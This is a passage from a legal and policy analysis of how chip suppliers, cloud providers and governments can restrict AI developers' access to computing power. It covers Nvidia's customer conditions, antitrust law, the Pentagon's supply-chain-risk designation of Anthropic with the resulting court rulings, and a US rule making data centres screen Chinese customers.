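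Two companies joined the programme at the start, Sharon AI with up to 40,000 chips and Firmus with up to 170,000. Nvidia had made $36 billion in commitments by late August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*.

In return for its help, Nvidia reportedly required some cloud companies to rent the chips only to customers it had approved. It also preferred them to divide the capacity among several smaller AI companies rather than rent it all to one large one, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026). Some cloud companies found these conditions more restrictive than they had expected.

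On 27 August the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia had put some of the deals on hold. Employees had warned that the programme could attract antitrust scrutiny and had asked how far Nvidia could go in telling customers how to run their businesses. Nvidia replied that its new business model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". That statement could be true even if Nvidia had paused several deals, although Tom's Hardware treats it as a denial. No regulator had opened an inquiry, so the objections that mattered came from Nvidia's own staff and the cloud companies.

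Nvidia's reasons were probably commercial, and none of these reports suggests that it was trying to make AI safer. Nvidia has to rent the chips itself if a customer leaves, and losing one large customer would empty a whole data centre at once. A large AI developer can also bargain harder over price and more easily move its work to Google's or Amazon's chips.

But a chipmaker that can choose its customers' customers for commercial reasons could also do so for safety reasons. It could, for instance, tell cloud companies to refuse any developer that had not tested its models for dangerous abilities. The instruction would reach the developer through the cloud company, as Mastercard's rules reach a website through a bank and a processor. A refused developer would hear from the cloud company and might never learn that Nvidia had made the decision.

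Nvidia can attach these conditions because small cloud companies need its credit and guarantees. It would have less power over the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can pay for chips without that help. Those three supply much of the computing power that frontier developers rent. Anthropic also has contracts with smaller cloud companies, including Nscale and Lambda, so such a condition might delay some of its expansion but would not stop it.

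A preference for small customers would be a crude safety rule. It would make it harder for any one developer to get enough chips for a frontier training run, which some people worried about AI might welcome. But it would also favour a small developer with no safety staff over a large one with hundreds.

### What competition law allows

American law generally lets a company choose its customers. *United States v. Colgate* (1919) concerned a soap maker that refused to supply shops that sold its products too cheaply. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could decide whom to deal with and announce its conditions in advance, unless it was trying to create or keep a monopoly. SpaceX has about 3% of the cloud market, so it can probably rely on this principle if it drops Anthropic.

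Nvidia is in a weaker legal position because its chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. American courts rarely find that a company with less than half of a market has monopoly power, and they find it much more readily above about 70%, so Nvidia could dispute a claim that it has such power. European courts presume that a company with half of a market is dominant.

If the reports are right, Nvidia also asked cloud companies to agree to refuse customers on its behalf, which goes further than refusing a customer itself. American antitrust law covers such agreements even when the supplier has no monopoly. Since *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), a case about a television maker that limited where its dealers could sell, courts have weighed the harm such restrictions do to competition against their benefits.

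Nvidia could justify some vetting of customers because it guarantees the rent. It would find it much harder to justify a ban on renting to AI companies that also used Google's chips, because the ban would protect its own sales. Nobody has reported such a ban, but a preference for small developers could have a similar effect, since large developers are best able to use rival chips.

A developer that Nvidia refused to approve could also argue that Nvidia was protecting a competitor in which it had a financial interest. The Next Web reports that Nvidia took more than $40 billion of stakes in AI companies in 2026, and PYMNTS cites a report that it offered guarantees of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's data-centre leases.

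If Nvidia refused to supply one reckless developer, and the refusal protected neither its chip sales nor its investments, Nvidia might not need a safety reason to defend itself under US antitrust law. The developer might have no claim, because courts require evidence of harm to competition, not only to a customer that lost its supplier.

If the developer had that evidence, safety would probably be a weak defence. The closest precedent is a European case, *Hilti v Commission* (1991). Hilti dominated the market for construction nail guns and obstructed other companies that made nails to fit them. It argued that the rival nails were dangerous. The court pointed out that Britain had product safety laws and authorities to enforce them, and that Hilti had not asked those authorities to act. It held that a dominant company should not take it upon itself to remove products that it considers dangerous.

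Nvidia could try to distinguish itself from Hilti by arguing that it had nobody to report a dangerous developer to, because no American authority licenses frontier AI models. It would have a better chance if it applied a published test equally to every developer, including those it had invested in. A court might still decide that Congress should fill the regulatory gap. A company doesn't need this argument when the law requires it to screen customers, as chip export controls sometimes do.

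Competing suppliers that agreed to refuse the same developer would face more legal risk than a supplier that refused alone. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected safety as a justification for agreeing not to compete. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft jointly refused a developer they considered reckless, they could expect a court to reject a safety defense too. But if only one of them refused, the developer could still try the other two.

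## The Pentagon's attempt to make suppliers drop Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all sell to the military, and Anthropic depends on them for chips and computing power. Officials who want a bank to drop a customer usually ask in private, but Hegseth made his demand in a post on X. He was responding to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its model, Claude, for two purposes, and did not accuse the company of building an unsafe model.

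### Anthropic's two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them were looser than for ordinary customers, and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They still forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted these terms for about two years. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

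In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. For example, an agency can lawfully buy more location records and browsing histories from data brokers than its analysts could ever read, and an AI model could read them all.

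The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier making such decisions. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* reports the Pentagon's view that both exceptions had many grey areas and that it could not argue individual cases with a private company. For example, if software picks a target and an officer has ten seconds to cancel the strike, people could reasonably disagree about whether the weapon is autonomous. The Pentagon said that it had its own procedures for deciding how to use what it bought, and that the law already set the limits.

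Two incidents made officials more suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that at a December meeting Anthropic proposed that the military phone the company in real time if it needed an exception. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

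The Pentagon had a good argument for buying from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. But on 24 February Hegseth told him that if Anthropic did not accept the new term by that Friday, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since Claude would have to be both too risky to use and too important to lose. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

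### The statement of 27 February

President Trump responded on Friday afternoon by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that, effective immediately, "no contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Axios' source said Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal at the time.

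Anthropic could easily afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Contracting records show that the Pentagon paid it only $2 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026), while the company's revenue was running at $14 billion a year.

The phrase "any commercial activity" was much more dangerous because it covered companies that sell to Anthropic as well as those that buy from it. Read literally, it meant that Amazon had to stop renting machines to Anthropic, and Nvidia had to stop supplying it with chips, or give up their military contracts. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told Bloomberg that barring Anthropic from dealing with military contractors would be "a death blow". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would also have to sell their shares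 in Anthropic.

### How far the two statutes reach

Hegseth's post cited no law. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, both much narrower than his post.

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, when it was worried about foreign attacks on military computers. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. If a supplier poses that risk, the Pentagon can exclude it from contracts for those systems, including as a subcontractor.

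The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 law that covers information technology more widely. It refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and adds the vaguer phrase "otherwise manipulate" to the list of that person's possible acts. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that an agency can use the statute to refuse contracts with a supplier and to bar subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work.

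| What a military contractor might do | Hegseth's statement | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring in Anthropic as a subcontractor on a Pentagon system | Forbidden | Forbidden for national security systems | Forbidden |
| Use Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for the Pentagon | Forbidden | Allowed, according to the Justice Department | Unclear |
| Use Claude for civilian customers | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
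| Sell chips or computing power to Anthropic | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department explained in court how it reads § 3252. The department added that the Pentagon could still tell contractors not to use Claude to write Pentagon software, but would need an authority other than § 3252 to do so.

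Both statutes concern what goes into the government's systems. When Amazon rents machines to Anthropic, nothing goes into a Pentagon system, so neither law gives the Pentagon legal grounds to object.

Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* compares Hegseth's statement with Section 889, often called the Huawei ban, which stops federal contractors from using certain Chinese telecoms equipment even in their private business. But Congress wrote that ban into law, and it concerns the use of particular equipment. Hegseth claimed a wider power over an American company without any such law.

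### Who stopped using Claude and who kept supplying Anthropic

After the formal designations, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from military systems within 180 days. Civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the State Department had already begun to drop Claude because of Trump's order. One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

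Private contractors had to guess which instruction applied to them. Lockheed Martin said it would follow Trump's and the Pentagon's direction and look for other models (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). It expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single AI supplier. Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Palantir was in a harder position because it used Claude for its most sensitive military work, and Axios expected it to need a deal with one of Anthropic's competitors.

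Many companies became cautious before they knew what the law required. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask about the consequences of dealing with it. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, told clients that Hegseth's ban appeared to exceed § 3252 but "could be enforced informally". They advised contractors to review their use of Anthropic's technology in government work and prepare alternatives. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that larger contractors might also tell their subcontractors to stop using Claude on covered contracts.

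This caution made sense for a small contractor. Suppose a company earns $5 million a year from military work and would lose $40,000 by switching from Claude to another model. Even a 1% chance of losing the military work costs it $50,000 on average, so switching is cheaper. This holds even if the company thinks the order is illegal, as long as it believes the Pentagon might act on it.

Anthropic's largest suppliers had far more to lose by dropping it. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share, is worth at most $9 billion over several years. By October, Anthropic's spending commitments to Amazon and Google were each more than ten times as large. Some of those commitments came after Hegseth's statement, and the cloud companies have other government business, but the difference in size helps explain why they did not drop Anthropic. SpaceX, which earns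 much of its income from military and other government launches, even became a supplier in May, when it leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

However, the suppliers were not especially brave. A court had blocked Hegseth's statement by the end of March, so nobody knows what Amazon or Nvidia would have done if the Pentagon had told them to choose between it and Anthropic. None of Anthropic's big suppliers filed a brief in its own name in the D.C. Circuit appeal. Trade associations filed one for the industry (TechNet, 2026), and some Google and OpenAI employees filed another in a personal capacity. A group of former defence and intelligence officials sent a letter of concern to Congress.

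Anthropic's investors were cautious too. Several told Bloomberg that they or others disagreed with Amodei but did not want to challenge him publicly or even privately, and one said some backers feared the company would look anti-American. Others supported Anthropic, and some pointed out how little the government paid it.

The total loss is uncertain. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions would reduce its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government offered no competing estimate, but Anthropic had an interest in a high figure. The dispute also brought Anthropic customers, with more than a million people a day signing up for Claude in the first week of March. The government cited the company's growth that spring as evidence that the designation had done little harm. Judge Rita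 Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the restrictions, and it cannot show what they would have done had they stayed in force.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts because each statute has its own route for appeals. It filed the California case on 9 March, and on 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary order blocking Trump's instruction to agencies, Hegseth's statement and the § 3252 designation. That was fast for a court, but Hegseth's statement had already been in effect for 27 days. Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, six months after the statement.

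The government no longer defended the ban on commercial activity. It admitted that no statute authorised it and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. On this reading, the post only announced a decision, and the formal designation a few days later was the action with legal effect. This reading has some merit, because officials often exaggerate on social media and the Pentagon did then go through a formal process.

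Lin rejected the argument, mainly because Hegseth himself had issued the ban, in unqualified words and with immediate effect. He had also never withdrawn it. At an earlier hearing, the government's lawyer had refused to agree to an order against the ban and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed". The Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have enforced the ban by quietly giving the next contract to another company. A company that lost a contract this way would have struggled to prove why.

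On § 3252, Lin found that the Pentagon had no reason to think Anthropic would sabotage anything. The law describes covert tampering, and openly refusing a contract term is nearly the opposite. The Pentagon based its whole case on a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, although the Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures the Pentagon had considered, but he mentioned none in his letters.

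Officials' dealings with Anthropic also made the alarm hard to believe. On 2 March Michael wrote that the company was an "unacceptable national security threat", but two days later he emailed it that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, officials were talking to Anthropic about using its new model, Mythos, for cybersecurity.

Lin also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Unlike the NRA, which had to persuade judges that a regulator's remarks to insurers were threats, Anthropic could point to a published order. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused without public comment, and that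 it had kept negotiating after Amodei publicly criticised its position. Lin thought the continued talks showed that officials did not really see Anthropic as dangerous.

Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. It also did not compensate Anthropic for any customers it had lost.

### The appeals court ruling

The § 4713 designation stayed in force throughout. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend it, and on 8 April three judges refused. According to MeriTalk, they weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. Contractors that spring therefore faced two designations based on nearly the same facts, one that a court had blocked and one that still applied.

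On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that § 4713 does not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They found it enough that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that could stop it from doing what the military wants.

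The majority read the speech evidence differently from Lin. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still offered it $200 million. Amodei published a long essay about the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026, and the talks continued. The Pentagon acted only after he definitively refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the conclusion that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

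This is a good explanation of why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but a weaker one of why Hegseth tried to stop everyone else from trading with Anthropic, since a customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can ordinarily just leave. However, that ban was under review in the California court. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the § 4713 designation, and its ruling did not reinstate the ban. It also wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

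Anthropic also complained that the Pentagon had given it no warning. The majority replied that any error was harmless, because Anthropic received the Pentagon's reasons on 19 March and answered them, and Hegseth still reaffirmed the designation in June. An earlier hearing might well have failed too, since Hegseth had written in February that his decision was final. But Anthropic's customers had to decide in March whether to leave, so an appeal to the same official three months later was of little use to the company.

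Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" must mean something deceptive because it appears in a list with "sabotage", and that an honest restriction in a contract does not count. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

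### Whether a developer's influence over its model is a security risk

The majority's view deserves to be taken seriously, even by people who think Hegseth behaved badly. Claude comes closer than a tank to having opinions about the war it is used in, because Anthropic trains it to follow a written set of principles. A commander may not discover how Claude applies them until the middle of an operation. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from doing what they wanted. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, found that Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

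Anthropic showed in the California case that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, so the Pentagon's original fear that the company could switch Claude off during a battle was unfounded. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. In mid-March Michael was still warning the court that Anthropic might cut off access during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions.

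The worry about new versions is more reasonable. The Pentagon could keep the version it has already tested, but its opponents would go on improving theirs. The majority wrote that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Each upgrade gives the Pentagon a model that Anthropic has retrained and that may refuse different requests. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every version first, and Lin saw no evidence that these tests were inadequate. The tests would probably catch a model that refused to plan an air strike, but they might miss one that planned strikes slightly less well in situations nobody had thought to test.

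But the same is true of every AI developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose workings people cannot inspect, but said it no longer trusted Anthropic. Yet OpenAI, which quickly agreed to replace Anthropic on classified systems, said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is not obvious why the Pentagon was willing to discuss those limits with OpenAI if they were dangerous in Anthropic's contract.

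The majority's reading could also reach cloud companies. Section 4713 covers the risk that somebody may "deny" the use of a product, and a cloud company can do that much more directly than Anthropic. Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli military unit in 2025 because of how the unit was using them. If it reserved the right to do the same to the Pentagon, Hegseth could presumably call that a supply chain risk too. Cloud companies that want military work would then have to give up the kind of conditions that people worried about AI might want them to impose.

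Even if the security argument is right, it justifies only removing Claude from military systems. Stopping Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic would not make any Pentagon computer safer, but it would punish Anthropic for insisting on a safety limit. Proposals to use cloud companies against reckless developers tend to assume that the government will choose the right targets. In this case, the government tried to use the same dependence on suppliers against a developer that thought its model was not ready to kill people without supervision.

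### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

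The September ruling made contractors cautious again. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what could get them excluded. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping entirely would go well beyond what the designation requires. It would also give Hegseth part of what he asked for in February, even though the government has admitted he had no power to order it.

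## The US rule that makes data-centre operators screen foreign AI developers

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department published a rule restricting AI developers, mostly Chinese ones. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs an American licence to rent large numbers of advanced US chips to a company whose head office or ultimate parent is in China. The operator has to find out which of its customers the rule covers. By contrast, no law allowed Hegseth to tell Anthropic's suppliers to stop doing business with it.

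### How Chinese developers rented chips they could not buy

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia would need a licence to ship these chips to a developer in Hangzhou, but a company in Malaysia could buy them, install them in its own data centre and rent them to the developer over the internet. The developer would get the same computing power without any chip entering China.

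The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, had itself left this route open. It advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. This mattered little until advanced AI came to depend on scarce computing power. By 2026, companies such as Singapore-based Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia. They could lawfully serve Chinese companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). US officials also suspect Megaspeed of sending chips on to China, which was illegal all along.

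Besides the 2024 draft on identity checks, which never became final, earlier measures had dealt with parts of the problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controls on the weights of some models. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework. That month the bureau also warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of some chip sales to China, with a know-your-customer condition. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* reports that on 31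 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that chips sold to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary also need a licence. That requirement dated from 2023, but Holland & Knight (2026) notes that companies had asked whether it was still in force. A Chinese developer could still rent chips abroad for ordinary commercial purposes.

### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies export controls to the chips rather than to the rental of computing power. US export law already treats a change in the user or use of a controlled item as a transfer that may need a licence, even if the item stays where it is. The bureau could therefore regulate cloud companies without declaring all cloud computing an export.

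The rule creates several separate duties:

| Situation | Who needs a licence | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody ships chips to a data centre, knowing that it will supply a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company | The company shipping the chips | 19 November 2026 |
| A data centre that already has the chips starts supplying such a customer | The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer | 19 November 2026 |
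| A data centre was already supplying such a customer before the rule | The data centre, if it wants to continue | 17 February 2027 |
| Somebody ships chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them | The company shipping the chips, unless the recipient is American-owned | 19 November 2026, with extra time for some shipments already on their way |

"Chinese" is shorthand here for any company with a head office or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The rule counts Hong Kong as part of China. A company's place of incorporation doesn't matter, so the rule covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing developer but not the Beijing office of a French company.

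The rule covers advanced AI chips, the computers and servers that contain them, and related software and technology. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the usual exception for foreign goods with a small share of American parts does not apply. The rule therefore covers a server that a Taiwanese factory builds around Nvidia chips. It calls this "Super Intelligence" technology because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence", but it applies to chips that have been on sale for years.

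The last row of the table has a different purpose from the others. The bureau thinks chips sent to those five countries are especially likely to end up somewhere forbidden, so it wants to approve the shipments even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American-owned companies are exempt from this requirement as long as the bureau receives monthly reports. They still need a licence to rent a large number of chips to a Chinese developer.

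Companies have to look into who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers. The licence requirement for shipping chips to a data centre applies only if the company has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, but US export law defines knowledge broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can also infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoided finding out. An operator that believed a well-forged document would have a defence, but one that never asked why all its customer's engineers logged in from Hangzhou probably would not.

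Under ordinary export law, a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The government can also impose a civil penalty of $300,000, adjusted upwards for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. For 1,000 chips at $30,000 each, that would be $60 million. Under the rule, a data centre that keeps serving an existing Chinese customer without a licence risks "future export restrictions". These could be worse than the ordinary penalties, because a cloud company that can't buy new chips will struggle to stay in business.

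### What counts as a large amount of computing power

The licence requirement for serving Chinese customers applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100's top speed on 16-bit numbers is about 1,000 trillion operations a second.

1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP per chip

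12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, or fewer of a newer and faster chip. This is far below the thresholds in earlier American proposals. Executive Order 14110 required owners to report clusters that were at least about 130 times as powerful. At 34% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the order's reporting threshold for a training run.

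But a low threshold makes some sense if the aim is to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, rather than to find the world's largest models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, one of the best available to download at the end of 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. A cluster of 750 could do that in five months, so a threshold of 100,000 chips would have missed it.

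A developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of several data centres. To prevent this, the rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share resources and balance their work as a single system. But if the sites belong to different companies, each operator may know only about its own 700 chips. Training one large model across several distant sites would be slow and awkward, whereas answering users' questions is easy to divide because each site can run its own copy of the model. The rule therefore probably restricts training more than use.

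### A request to rent 1,000 chips in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor with 5,000 H100s. A Singapore start-up asks to rent 1,000 of them for six months to train a language model.

The operator checks who owns the start-up. Singapore's company register lists a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which doesn't publish its shareholders, so the operator asks the start-up for the rest of the ownership chain. An AI developer in Hangzhou owns the holding company, so the start-up counts as Chinese under the rule, even if all its staff are Singaporean.

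Next the operator works out the size of the order. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of 16 million, which is above the limit. An order for 700 would total 11.2 million, and whether it exceeded the limit would be less certain because summaries of the rule differ. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as covering computing power supplied to "companies" with Chinese parents, while other summaries refer to a single entity. An operator that already rented 200 H100s to another Chinese customer would be wise to add them, bringing the total to 14.4 million.

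The operator also has to check what the start-up will do with the chips, because the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. The start-up wants to train a language model, so it does not qualify. ByteDance would be a harder case because it owns TikTok, which depends on recommendations, but also develops chatbots. If an operator rented ByteDance 1,000 chips for recommendations, it could not easily tell whether ByteDance later used them to train a chatbot, since providers do not normally see their customers' code.

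The operator now needs a licence. The bureau will decide case by case, so neither company can be sure of the result. The start-up also depends on the operator to make a good application on its behalf. The operator may decide that applying isn't worth the trouble when a Japanese customer would take the same chips right away. The start-up would then lose the chips without any official considering its request.

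If the start-up had signed its contract in October, the operator would have until 17 February 2027 to obtain the licence. A pending application would not be enough, so a slow decision could end the contract just as a refusal would.

The operator's duties also continue after it accepts a harmless customer. If a Thai company rented 1,000 chips in January and a Chinese company bought the Thai company in June, the operator would need a licence to keep serving it, because its parent would now be Chinese.

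A Chinese investor with a minority stake is harder for the operator to assess. If a Chinese technology company is the largest shareholder in a Singapore company, with 20%, the Singapore company still has its head office in Singapore and may well have no parent. The operator has to investigate the Chinese stake, but may then find that no licence is necessary and have to trust its own conclusion enough to sign the contract.

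The operator would not learn from the checks whether the start-up's model was dangerous. A Chinese developer that tested its models thoroughly would need the same licence as one that did no testing, and a reckless Canadian developer would need none. The bureau says it wants to deny hostile governments AI that could help with weapons, spying and cyberattacks. Nationality is of some use for that purpose, because the Chinese government can demand help from companies under its control, but it is a very poor guide to which developers are careless.

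### Treasury's authorship and the response abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a 2026 press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

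The phrase reads like an agency distancing itself from its own rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained the week before that the Commerce Department was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang had resigned that week after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that President Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments, and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

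The rule may be sound even though another department wrote it in a hurry, as its threshold and exemption suggest some attention to detail. But data-centre operators will take their questions to the bureau, whose staff must now explain and apply a text they did not write. Affected companies had no chance to comment before the rule took effect, because export law lets the government skip the usual consultation. They have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

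The same law makes it hard to challenge the bureau in court, because it exempts the bureau's decisions under it from the statute that companies normally use to sue federal agencies. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but a Malaysian data centre would have little chance of succeeding with one, and its Chinese customer would have even less.

Morrison Foerster objects to another part of the rule, which contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. The bureau's advice of 2009 and 2014 gave data-centre operators good reason to think they were. If officials now take a different view, operators might face questions about contracts they signed years ago, and nervous operators would have another reason to avoid Chinese customers.

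Singapore's government responded cautiously, saying it was studying the measure, talking to the companies affected and asking Washington how Singapore companies could keep "trusted access" to chips. A spokesperson quoted in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) said the country did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use their chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). The offer is sensible for a small country that needs the chips, and local inspectors could help a great deal because American officials cannot enter buildings in Singapore at will.

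Singapore also had complaints. Its home affairs ministry has said that the US Justice Department and the FBI gave little help with its investigation into false declarations about servers, despite repeated requests. And the bureau reserves the right to punish countries that "tolerate evasion", with measures such as import restrictions and tougher chip licensing. Singapore has some reason to feel badly treated if it could be punished for its companies' evasion but gets little US help investigating it.

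The exemption for American companies gives them an advantage over local ones. Garekar describes a "two-tier operating environment" in Singapore, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google can import chips without the licences that a local data centre needs. She also suggests that the rule could end the region's data-centre boom. That may be too pessimistic, since American companies can keep building there, but a local company waiting for a licence could easily lose a customer to Amazon. The bureau would then have fewer operators to watch, but the three companies that already dominate the market would gain more of it.

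### Whether operators are turning away Chinese customers altogether

Data-centre operators could refuse every customer with a Chinese connection, as banks did when they stopped serving every bank in some countries. A Malaysian operator has a strong incentive to do so, because the worst penalty is the same however small the customer is.

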